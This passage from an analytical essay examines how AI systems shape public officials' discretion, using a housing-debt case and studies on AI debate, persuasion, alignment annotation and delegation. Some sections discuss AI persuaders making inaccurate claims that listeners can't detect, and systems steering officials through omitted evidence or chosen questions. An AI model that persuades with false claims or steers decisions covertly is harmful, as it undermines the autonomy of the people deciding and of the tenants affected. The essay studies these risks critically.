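The chatbot's lack of a personal stake has benefits too. A colleague who argued for recovery at a meeting may defend that position out of pride, and the official may find it awkward to cut him off. She can close a chatbot mid-sentence without offending anyone. But the interests of the city or the vendor can still shape its arguments.

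### Experiments on deliberation and debate

In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether people make better decisions when they discuss them with an AI system. All 153 participants had been admitted to an American graduate programme. Each judged whether the university would accept four synthetic applications. A simple statistical model supplied the AI's opinions, and GPT-3.5-turbo conducted the conversation. The researchers chose hard cases on which the statistical model was right only about half the time.

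One group worked alone. Another made a prediction, saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, and could then revise the prediction. The third, the deliberation group, first entered how much each attribute, such as the applicant's grades, should count for or against admission. They then saw the AI's figures and could discuss the differences. The table compares the two groups that used AI, in per cent.

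| Result | Explained recommendation | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Shared the AI's answer when it was wrong | 65 | 47 |
| Departed from the AI's answer when it was right | 29 | 32 |

People who deliberated rejected many more wrong answers and only slightly more right ones. Suspicion alone would have made them reject right answers much more often too, and their accuracy would hardly have changed. However, neither group differed significantly from people who worked alone, so the experiment shows that deliberation was better than an explained recommendation, but not that it was better than no AI. The deliberation group also had to judge every attribute separately before seeing the AI's view, which may have helped as much as the conversation did.

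In this design the AI could change its mind as well. If *A* is its figure for an attribute, *H* the person's figure, *U* the AI's uncertainty and *S* the strength of the person's argument (both between 0 and 1), its new figure is

((1 − U) × A + S × H) / (1 − U + S).

Suppose the AI counts an applicant's grades as −10, the person counts them as +10, and *U* is 0.2. A strong argument, with *S* at 0.8, moves the AI's value to 0. A weak one, with *S* at 0.2, still moves it to −6. The language model rates the arguments, and any rating above zero moves the AI's value toward the person's. An official using such a system should therefore not take a small shift toward her view as a sign that her argument was good.

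*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compares hearing both sides of an argument with hearing one. Its five experiments involved a total of 507 people and covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. Each participant chose between a true statement and a false one, then chose again after the AI had argued. In the debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns each, of at most 100 words per turn. In the consultancy condition, a single model argued for whichever statement the researchers had assigned it, and the participant could question it.

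The researchers also asked about people's general beliefs beforehand and arranged for roughly half of each group to start with a false one. Someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will probably also give the wrong answer to a question about American policy towards them. This mix let the researchers see whether debate corrected mistaken people or misled those who were right.

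Carro and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, which corrected far more beliefs than it reversed. With a single advocate, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could be due to chance, while people's confidence increased. Being able to question the machine therefore wasn't enough to protect people, who seem to have needed someone to argue the other side.

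The evidence for debate is weaker than those figures suggest. The debate group happened to start well below the 50 per cent that guessing would give, so it had more room to improve. The percentages also imply only 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the other, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could be due to chance. When participants read a debate and then discussed it with two language models, each assigned to one side, the discussion raised their accuracy only from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which wasn't significant either.

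A city might consider having a second AI system judge the debate to save time. Carro and colleagues tried this with several models and got mixed results. When they instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, it chose the true statement 13.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 8.1 per cent afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same kind of instruction, improved from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent.

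All these tasks had a correct answer, so the results are relevant to factual questions, such as whether the £900 is still in the tenant's account, but not to questions of hardship.

### How persuasive the machines are

In those experiments, the researchers wanted people to judge well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI systems can change people's opinions when persuasion is the goal. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

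The human persuaders had strong incentives. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows each group's average change in agreement relative to the comparison group, and how much further the AI systems moved people.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change they achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
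|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then invited the debaters back, and 43 came. For eight hours they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement could have been due to chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

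In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6p, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3p.

The effects faded over time. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift. But for an official who decides a file the same afternoon, the immediate effect is what matters.

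### Speed, claims and accuracy

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Hackenburg and colleagues think that factual claims explain most of this. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims persuaded more. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54 per cent, which implies a total of roughly five. They were still as persuasive as the restricted AI, which made about 12.

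Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. We should worry more that listeners couldn't tell the difference. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones.

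These are correlations, because the researchers did not randomly assign false claims to conversations. All the conversations were typed exchanges between strangers. The software stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared text, though many campaigners could do this in practice.

A housing office could still learn from the experiment on speed. If the official needs a minute to check each page reference, 37 claims would take her more than half an hour. The city could have the system present its three strongest reasons and wait for her reply before it adds more.

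### When persuasion infringes autonomy

None of this shows that the AI systems infringed anyone's autonomy, because we can't infer from the size of a change in opinion how it came about. A good teacher also changes minds quickly, and someone who changes her opinion of a policy because she has learned relevant facts is governing herself well.

It would help to know whether the person had a realistic chance to examine what she read. Participants could end the conversation after two exchanges, but 37 claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the long, rapid messages may have given people less opportunity to think of counterarguments. They also note that opinions formed with little scrutiny usually fade faster, whereas the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'. This counts somewhat against the idea that people stopped thinking.

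We would also need to know whether bad reasons moved her as much as good ones. Researchers could test this by inserting false claims into randomly chosen conversations, telling people afterwards which claims were false, and asking for their opinion again. If they returned to their earlier view, their opinion still depended on reasons they accepted. If they kept the new opinion and couldn't say what now supported it, the case that the machine had infringed their autonomy would be much stronger.

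True claims can still mislead by omission, as when the system never mentions the doctor's letter. If the official would have waived the debt on seeing the letter, and someone configured the system to omit such evidence, that person has steered her decision by controlling what she could reason about. If a scanning fault caused the omission, her decision was badly informed, but nobody manipulated her.

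### An AI that asks questions

One response is to build systems that don't try to persuade at all. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) starts from a dilemma. People who refuse AI assistance may become unable to cope with complicated choices, and so lose agency, the ability to pursue their aims effectively. But if they accept it, they may end up with an "autocomplete for life" and lose autonomy, because their judgments are no longer their own.

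Koralus worries particularly about nudges, which influence people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options. An employer uses one when it enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out. Everyone can see that policy and argue about it. If an AI system nudged every person differently, nobody could compare experiences, and the public would find it hard to hold anyone responsible. Central steering would also deprive people of chances to learn from their own choices, and they need that learning when circumstances change.

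Koralus's model for a better system is a philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has considered the important questions but leaves the answers to her. He thinks a question can change someone's view and the new view will still be her own. Suppose you believe that looking at your watch is enough to know the time. Someone then asks whether you would know it was noon if your watch had stopped at twelve and you happened to look at it at noon. You will probably say no, and you will have used your own judgment to reach that answer, even though someone else raised the question.

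Koralus explains this with the idea of "erotetic equilibrium" ("erotetic" means "about questions"). A person's judgment is in equilibrium if she would still hold it after considering any of an appropriate range of questions. She doesn't have to consider them all, which would paralyse her, but she must respond when one comes up. The official's judgment that the tenant can afford to repay is not in equilibrium, because she would abandon it if anyone asked whether he still has the £900. On Koralus's account, a system that asks her this helps her towards a judgment she can keep.

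The appropriate questions come from communities that know a subject and have learned over time which tests a sound judgment must pass. Koralus calls a structured set of these questions an "inquiry complex". He wants users to own and control their systems and to choose which communities' questions they draw on. This freedom to choose suits private life better than the housing office, where an official who dislikes leniency could pick questions that favour strict decisions. Officials, tenants' advisers and the finance department could instead agree on a common list.

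The most serious objection to the proposal is that a system can also steer the official by choosing which questions to ask. It could ask her whether the tenant read his award letter, whether he could work more hours, and whether a waiver would be fair to people who repaid. Each question is reasonable, but together they lead her towards recovering the money, and none would make her think of his daughter's asthma. She may even be less alert to being steered by questions than by arguments. By Stevens and Casey's reasoning, an open argument prompts her to examine it because it is presented as a reason. "Could he work more hours?" brings a reason to mind without making a claim she could challenge.

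Koralus accepts much of this. He grants that asking questions alone doesn't guarantee autonomy and that the tutor's opinion influences which questions come up. He answers that the questioner must be trying to help the other person find the truth. In a later lecture published by Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, he said that philosophers differ from sophists, who ask questions in order to win, by their aim rather than by any fixed sequence of questions. He wondered whether an AI system would need some autonomy of its own to have the philosopher's aim.

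The proposal is hard to put into practice because the official can't tell a system's aim from its questions. But the city could look for steering across many files. For example, experienced caseworkers could mark each question from 100 old cases as likely to favour recovery, a waiver or neither, and the city could check whether the system leans one way more than the files justify. It could also let the official and the tenant add questions. Koralus offers a philosophical argument and a list of design requirements, but reports no experiment on whether people who use such a system judge better.

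### Testing the official's exchange

The city can ask whether the official could state, attack and reject the machine's reasons. To state them, she should be able to turn off the screen and say what the recommendation is based on. She has understood the argument if she says "he had £900 in March, so he can afford £15 a week", but not if she can only repeat the system's conclusion that the case for recovery is stronger.

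To attack the argument, she must know what evidence would defeat it and be able to look for that evidence, which here is the April statement she can open. If the system relies on a repayment forecast that the vendor keeps secret, she can understand the argument but not test it. To reject the argument, she must be able to reach the opposite conclusion and act on it. She can't do this if the system produces new reasons faster than she can read them and she gives in because she is tired.

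An official could do all of this and still be misled if the important objection never came up. So the city also has to test whether the exchange would expose a bad reason. It could add one false claim to each of 20 old files, such as that the tenant has savings when a later statement shows they have been spent, and count how many the officials catch. If they catch 14 when the system presents both sides and 6 when it argues only for recovery, the city has good grounds for requiring the system to present both sides.

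This test works for facts. For judgements about hardship, the city could give the same files to two groups of officials, one using a system that argues for recovering the debt and the other using a system that argues for waiving it. Suppose the first group waives 30 per cent of the debts and the second 70 per cent. The city could then show each group the other's arguments. If their decisions converged, each group had lacked relevant reasons and used them once it saw them. If the gap remained, the side that the system happened to argue first would still be influencing which tenants had to repay.

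## What discretion is and who holds it

Discretion is the latitude that a role or rule leaves its holder to choose among permitted outcomes. A hardship rule that says only that officials "may" waive debts gives discretion to the official, but whoever configures the system she works with can influence how she uses it. If officials waive 30 per cent of debts with one system and 70 per cent with another, both groups may still be following the rule. How much discretion an official could lose this way depends on what "may" allows her to decide.

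### Three senses of discretion

In his essay "The Model of Rules" (1967), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished three things people mean when they say that someone has discretion:

- **Judgment in applying a standard.** A lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant has to judge who they are, but the order binds him, and he would disobey it by taking five recruits.
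- **Finality.** A baseball umpire at second base has discretion in this sense if the head umpire can't replace his call with a different one.
- **Freedom from a binding standard.** The lieutenant tells the sergeant to take any five men he likes, so he obeys whichever five he picks. Dworkin called this "strong" discretion.

The official needs judgment to decide whether recovery would cause hardship, because the rule doesn't define "hardship". She would need just as much judgment if the rule said that she "must" waive recovery in every case of hardship. But the standard still binds her. She would be wrong to say that a household with £900 a week left after rent and food was in hardship.

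Her decision is also close to final, since the tenant can challenge her use of discretion only by judicial review, but it can still be wrong.

If the official has strong discretion, it begins once she has found hardship, because the rule then allows her to grant a waiver but sets no standard for deciding whether she should. Dworkin thought that people with strong discretion could still be criticized for how they used it. A sergeant who is ordered to pick five men and chooses them out of spite has obeyed the order but acted badly. Similarly, an official who refused a waiver because she disliked the tenant's handwriting would be following the hardship rule but deciding unfairly.

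Philosophers disagree about how far such background standards reach. H. L. A. Hart held that legal rules do not settle some cases, and that judges must then choose, much as a lawmaker would. Dworkin replied that principles still bind judges in those cases, and that a judge weighing them can get the balance wrong. Their dispute was about judges, but it also bears on the waiver. On Hart's view, two careful officials can reach opposite outcomes without either making a mistake. If Dworkin's view carries over to the housing office, one of them has weighed the reasons wrongly, even if nobody can prove which. On either view, the city can check whether the software's recommendation rests on true and relevant reasons, which would rule out some answers and leave others open.

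### Autonomy, inconsistency and arbitrariness

Discretion belongs to a role, while autonomy concerns how a person governs herself. An official with complete discretion lacks autonomy if she signs whatever appears on her screen. If she instead applies a rigid rule that she has examined and would defend to anyone, she governs herself even though the rule leaves her no choice of outcome.

Latitude also allows inconsistency but doesn't make it inevitable. An official applying a rule that uses the word "may" can treat similar tenants alike for years, while two officials applying a strict rule can treat similar tenants differently because one of them misreads payslips.

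A decision is arbitrary if no relevant reason supports it. Deciding what to do about the tenant's debt by tossing a coin would be arbitrary, even though the rule permits either result. Two officials who disagree about whether his home matters more than £1,170 for other services are inconsistent, but each has a relevant reason. A city could reduce arbitrariness by requiring officials to give reasons, without removing their latitude.

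### Why front-line officials have discretion at all

The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), he argued that they have substantial discretion because their cases are too complicated to reduce to fixed procedures and because the work requires responding to people as well as to facts. For example, the people who write a hardship rule cannot list in advance every circumstance that might matter, such as a funeral, a clerk's lost note or a child with asthma.

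Lipsky also argued that these workers make policy. They have too many cases for the time available, so they develop routines, and the routines determine what the public gets. Suppose officials have 20 minutes for a file that needs an hour, so they read only the latest bank statement. Waivers then go to tenants who had one bad month but not to tenants with steady, low incomes. That becomes the city's hardship policy, although no councillor voted for it.

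Chang and Brewer (2022) describe the paradox in Lipsky's account that street-level work depends on expertise and discretion, but dense rules and clients' demands constrain it. An official may therefore formally have far more discretion than she has time to use. Software that reads all 41 pages could restore some of that discretion, but it could also replace her shortcut with one somebody else designed.

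### From the front line to the designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) follows this change in two Dutch agencies. For much of the twentieth century, officials who awarded student grants decided who was gifted and poor enough to qualify. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts and sometimes rang students to ask how they were getting on. They decided that a girl needed less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

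Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. By the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposed decision, though they were still formally responsible. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. Later, students began to enter their own data. Bovens and Zouridis call these stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy.

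Speeding fines changed faster. A police officer could once let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. From 1990, cameras and computers handled most cases. The law set a fixed fine for each amount over the limit, and a missing sign no longer reduced it.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turn a law into a program. These specialists must decide how to define vague terms and which databases to connect. In the student grant system, they translated the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. A designer who misreads a rule affects everyone's files, not just those of a single street-level official.

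The designers' choices can therefore amount to legislation, and Bovens and Zouridis want parliaments to review them in advance and agencies to publish their decision trees. They also report real gains from automation. A program isn't influenced by whether someone came by car, and they cite research in which legal quality rose when expert systems fully supported officials' decisions. Most errors in that research arose where the system gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too much. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that this may make the screen-level arrangement the worst of the three. It is also the arrangement most like the housing office.

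Their evidence comes from two agencies that made huge numbers of routine decisions, and they don't claim that teaching or nursing would change in the same way. They also expected some laws to be hard to automate. A rule such as "if income is below X, pay Y" is easy to program, but one that tells an official to weigh certain interests is not. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) later applied the term "system-level" to organisations that use data science to plan how they intervene.

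Bovens and Zouridis recommend protecting people whose cases don't fit the program with hardship clauses, which let a citizen point to special circumstances. The tenant's rule is such a clause. In 2002 it would have sent his file to a person because a decision tree couldn't process a doctor's letter. A language model can process the letter, so a city can now automate the exception as well as the rule. If it does, a tenant who was treated badly by one automated system may have his plea handled by another.

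### Artificial discretion

Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) introduced the term "artificial discretion" in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* to help public managers decide whether and how to use AI in work that requires discretion. They argue that AI both augments and replaces human discretion, and that managers can use it as easily to discriminate as to make treatment fairer. They also see AI as accelerating the earlier shift of discretion away from front-line staff.

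Dworkin's distinctions help show what is artificial about it. The system can do something like applying a vague standard, since it can read the file and classify the case as hardship. Its result is final only if the city arranges for nobody to review it. The rule leaves an official free to waive or not, so it is clearer to say that the system's output fills latitude that belongs to her role than to say that the system has that freedom.

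With an older program, one could at least ask the designer why savings above £500 led to a refusal. With a language model, perhaps nobody wrote such a rule. What the official sees on screen depends on the vendor's instructions and perhaps on a weight from the finance department, like the starting weights in an argument graph. It also depends on what the model learned when its developers trained it to prefer some answers to others.

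### Discretion in training a model

Developers call this training "alignment", which means making a system behave in line with people's intentions and principles. In a common method, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Other methods give an AI annotator a written list of principles.

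In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied the latitude this leaves annotators. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether to stop repaying a debt so that he can pay his rent. One answer explains his options in detail, and the other tells him to see a debt adviser. The principle "be helpful" favours the first answer and "refer to experts" favours the second. Buyl and colleagues call this conflict. There is consensus if at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other, and indifference if no principle favours either. An annotator who follows the principles has no choice under consensus and has to weigh them under conflict. Under indifference the principles don't constrain the annotator, which resembles Dworkin's strong discretion.

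They applied 21 principles from an earlier project to two public collections of human choices and had GPT-4o judge which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in about 15 to 20 per cent of answer pairs. The table gives results for one collection, which Anthropic had built to make chatbots less harmful. The last column shows the share of principle pairs that each annotator ranked in the opposite order from the people, with rankings inferred from choices made when principles conflicted.

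| Who chose | Went against consensus (per cent) | Ranked in opposite order (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9 | – |
| Reward model trained on their choices (Llama-3 8B) | 21.8 | 14.3 |
| Language model trained with a reward model (Llama-3 8B) | 67.3 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 | 52.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 35.1 |

The reward model learned people's priorities fairly well, but the language model trained with it did not. The language model's figure was 69.0 per cent before that training, so the training brought it no closer to those priorities. GPT-4o's very low score in the middle column is not evidence of good performance, because GPT-4o also determined what the consensus was.

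Buyl and colleagues call a choice arbitrary if it goes against the consensus of the principles, which is too strong. The people who made these choices had never seen the 21 principles, and may have had good reasons that weren't on the list. Consensus can also rest on a single principle if the other 20 favor neither option. The ranking results are more useful, because they show that training a model on people's choices doesn't guarantee that it will balance principles as those people did. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the tasks involved benefits.

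A city could use the same method on its own files. Buyl and colleagues give each principle a weight *w*, rather like a chess rating, so that the probability of principle 1 prevailing over principle 2 when they conflict is

1 / (1 + e^−(w₁ − w₂)).

Suppose "keep families housed" conflicts with "protect public money" in 100 old files. If experienced officials chose housing in 75 of them, their weight for housing is about 1.1 higher than their weight for public money. If the software recommends housing in only 40, its weight for housing is about 0.4 lower than its weight for public money. The software has then reversed the officials' priorities, even if each of its recommendations looks reasonable on its own.

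### The argument from individual justice

One reason to leave the decision to a person is that she might see what is different about this tenant. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, examines the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. He calls this individual justice and argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, makes a related objection to predictive algorithms in court, which derive their authority from facts about populations, while the law is committed to evaluating the individual. The argument can be set out like this:

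1. Justice requires the official to decide the tenant's case on its own merits.
2. Rules and statistical models treat a case as a member of a group.
3. A case can have a relevant feature that its group doesn't capture.
4. Only human judgment can recognise that such a feature matters.
5. So a person must have discretion over the case.

Two examples illustrate the second and third premises. Under a strict £20 threshold, the doctor's letter could make no difference to a tenant who would have £21 left. Even if 90 in 100 tenants with similar bank records repay without trouble, he might be one of the other ten.

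But people also generalise. The official recognises hardship because she has seen other households in it. If individual justice forbade all comparison with earlier cases, her experience would disqualify her. Under a more modest version of the first premise, she can use the categories she has but must remain open to facts that none of them covers.

That openness has drawbacks. The Dutch official who noticed the student's car was considering a fact that no form covered, but he didn't know whether the student had borrowed it. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, writes that AI could in theory address inconsistent decisions by low-level officials, but he also warns that AI is opaque.

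Suppose each case has a right answer, and a strict rule gets 90 of 100 cases right but fails on ten unusual ones. Officials with latitude get eight of those ten right, but they also depart from the rule wrongly in 12 ordinary cases, so they get only 86 right. If they departed wrongly in just five, they would get 93. Latitude is worth having only if officials correct more errors than they introduce. The total also doesn't show who bears the mistakes. If most of the wrong departures harmed women, as in the Dutch sewing example, a higher total might not justify them.

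Language models cast doubt on the fourth premise. A model can read the doctor's letter, connect damp temporary housing with a child's asthma, and cite this as a reason for a waiver, even when no rule mentions asthma and the form has no box for it. A defender of the premise can answer that the model still relies on patterns in its training data. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Rules, Standards, and Judicial Discretion* (Fagan and Levmore, 2019) points out that machine learning is less impressive when the future is unlike the past. The paper predates today's chatbots, but the worry still applies to them when a new kind of job contract appears or rents rise suddenly. It also applies to officials, since they learned from the past too.

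The city could test the premise by adding one unusual but relevant fact to each of 50 files and seeing whether officials and software change their decisions. It should also add striking but irrelevant facts, such as the car, because a decision-maker who reacts to everything unusual isn't exercising judgment. If the software did better than the officials with both kinds of fact, the fourth premise would be hard to maintain as a claim about what only people can notice.

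Even then, a single model that handles every file may miss the same circumstance every time. Different officials overlook different things, so a tenant whose circumstances one official misses might do better with another. Noticing the asthma also doesn't settle how much it should count against the lost money, and the city has given that decision to an official who can be asked to defend it.

### How much latitude to give

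Economists have studied how much latitude to give someone who knows more than you do but wants something slightly different. A delegate can use her knowledge only if she has some choice, but she can also use that choice to get what she prefers. According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), Bengt Holmström introduced the problem in 1977, and Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano extended it in 1991.

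Suppose the city thinks the right weekly deduction is between £5 and £15, depending on the file. Let 0 stand for £15 and 1 for £5, so higher numbers are more lenient. The right action on this scale is θ, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Only the official, who has read the file, knows θ. She prefers θ + b, where b is her bias. With b = 0.2, she would deduct £2 a week less than the city thinks right. "Bias" here means only a difference from the city's preferences, and her values may be better than the city's. The city's loss is the square of the distance between her action and θ.

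The city can choose between three arrangements:

- **A fixed action.** Everyone repays £10 a week, which is 0.5 on the scale. The average squared distance from 0.5 is 1/12, so the loss is 0.083.
- **Full latitude.** The official is always 0.2 too lenient, so the loss is 0.2² = 0.040.
- **A cap at 0.8.** She may choose any deduction of £7 or more. If θ is at most 0.6, she gets what she wants, which costs 0.04 in 60 per cent of files and so contributes 0.024. If θ is above 0.6, she would like to go beyond the cap and stops at 0.8. Adding up (0.8 − θ)² for θ from 0.6 to 1 gives (0.2³ + 0.2³) / 3, or about 0.005. The total is 0.029.

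For a cap *c* between b and 1, and a bias that isn't negative, the same steps give a loss of

b²(c − b) + ((1 − c)³ + b³) / 3.

This is smallest at c = 1 − b, which is 0.8 here. The cap applies to files with θ between 0.6 and 1. Their average θ is 0.8, so they get the action the city would choose if it knew only that θ was between those values. Holmström proved that letting the official choose any action up to a cap is optimal in this setting. The more biased the official, the lower the cap should be, and once b reaches 0.5 the city does best to fix the action itself.

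Ranges aren't always best. Ball and Gao report Melumad and Shibano's finding that the city should offer only two options if the bias changes sharply with θ. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) give conditions under which a range is optimal and show that these conditions hold when the delegate's preferences are close enough to the delegator's.

The model so far assumes that the official knows θ, but she has to read 41 pages to find out. Ball and Gao study a delegate who learns the right action only by making an effort. A delegate with little choice has little reason to make that effort, so latitude has the further benefit of motivating inquiry. If the bias is small, the city does best to forbid the middling action that an official would choose without reading the file. An official with b = 0.2 who knew nothing about the tenant would choose 0.7, or £8 a week. If the city banned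 deductions close to £8, she would have to guess whether he should pay more or less, or read the file to find out.

### When the bias is unknown or changes

A cap at 0.8 is right for a bias of 0.2. The next table shows what happens if the city sets that cap and the bias is not 0.2.

| Bias | Fixed action | Full latitude | Cap at 0.8 | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.003 | Full latitude: 0 |
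| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 | Cap at 0.8: 0.029 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.088 | Cap at 0.6: 0.075 |
| −0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.040 | Floor at 0.2: 0.029 |

With a bias of 0.4, the capped official does worse by the city's standards than a fixed deduction set without reading the file. With a bias of −0.2, she is harsher than the city wants and the cap never affects her. The city then needs a floor, meaning a maximum deduction of £13. If it doesn't know whether the bias is 0.2 or −0.2, it can require a deduction between £7 and £13 and lose 0.029 in either case. Laussel and Long (2019) reach a similar result for politicians whose preferences voters don't know, and recommend both a floor and a cap. They also find that the range should be wider when the circumstances the politician will face are more uncertain.

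Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, asks whether the city could make officials reveal their bias by letting them choose between sets of rules. One set might allow only moderate actions, while another allowed only more extreme ones, both strict and lenient. Less biased officials would choose the extremes because they value having both options. But offering the choice exposes the city to large errors. If it dislikes these enough, a single cap for everyone is best, whatever the mix of officials. Tanner assumes that the bias is never negative and that officials know their own bias.

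Software doesn't choose between rulebooks to suit its preferences, but the model can still describe a system whose output consistently differs from what the city wants. Suppose such a system sets the deductions with a bias of 0.2 under a cap of 0.8, and a vendor's update raises the bias to 0.4. The city's loss immediately triples, from 0.029 to 0.088, although every deduction is still within the permitted range. Officials' values usually change more slowly, and rarely all at once.

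The city can't observe θ, but it can count how many deductions are at the £7 limit. This would be 40 per cent of files before the update and 60 per cent afterwards. The share could also rise because a recession had left more tenants in hardship, in which case the system would be right to be more lenient. To distinguish the two causes, the city could run last year's files through the updated software. If those files reach the limit more often than they did originally, the rise is due to a change in the software rather than in the tenants' circumstances.

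## Who decides in practice when a person may override the machine

A city can let its officials choose any weekly deduction between £7 and £13. If an official always enters the figure that the software recommends, this discretion makes no difference to any tenant. To find out who decides, we have to know when the official would override the recommendation.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. People with formal authority often lack real authority. For example, a company's top executives often rubber-stamp the projects that its divisions propose, although they have the right to refuse.

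Their model explains why a sensible boss might do this. If she has studied the options, she picks her favourite, whatever her subordinate proposes. If she hasn't, she accepts his proposal as long as he is better informed and wants roughly what she wants, because choosing blindly would probably turn out worse. Suppose she has studied the options with probability *E*, her favourite is worth *B* to her, and his favourite is worth a fraction *α* of that on average. If he always has a proposal, she can expect

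E × B + (1 − E) × α × B,

before subtracting the effort of studying.

Here the official takes the boss's place and the software the subordinate's. She has time to master 20 files in 100, so *E* is 0.2. If the software's recommendations are on average worth 90 per cent as much to her as her own best decisions (*α* = 0.9), she gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 92 per cent of what she would achieve by mastering every file, so signing the other 80 unread looks reasonable. She keeps formal authority over those 80 files but has no real authority, because she signs whatever the software returns. If a vendor's update lowers *α* to 0.6, she gets only 68 per cent, and she can discover this only from the 20 files she still reads.

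Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency shift real authority to the subordinate. The city could therefore take away much of the official's control by doubling her caseload, without changing the hardship rule.

Like Ball and Gao, they argue that latitude motivates a subordinate to investigate. This doesn't apply to software, because being overruled doesn't discourage it. But the official might lose her motivation to investigate if her manager reverses most of her overrides.

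### Why the override rate is a poor test

An official's override rate doesn't show whether they are using their own judgment. Suppose two officials each accept 98 of 100 recommendations. One reads every file and disagrees with the software twice. The other reads none of the files and rejects two recommendations because the draft letters have the wrong address. Only the first is judging the cases. A high rate can mislead too, because someone who rejected a fifth of all recommendations at random would look independent without knowing anything about the tenants.

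A more informative question is what the official would have done if the recommendation had been different. As with one-sided arguments, the city could test this on two groups of officials, reversing the recommendation for one group. If officials waive 90 per cent of debts when the software recommends a waiver and 15 per cent when it recommends recovery, the recommendation settles most cases. If the figures are 60 and 55 per cent, the officials mostly decide for themselves.

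In Kentucky, bail judges, who decide whether defendants stay in jail before trial, received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* reports that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. McKay's *Who decides?* (2025) points out that decisions changed even when the predictions of risk did not. The judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright suggests that the recommendation changed the consequences of certain decisions for the judge, perhaps because a judge who follows official advice is easier to defend if things go wrong.

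Reversing the software's recommendations shows how much they influence officials, but officials are not wrong to follow a good one. The city also needs to know whether officials override the software when it is wrong, whether they have the time and information to notice its errors, and who chose the options on their screens.

### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study what people do when the machine is wrong. Workers on the county's hotline decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turns administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home scored 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and workers could decline to investigate it only with a supervisor's approval.

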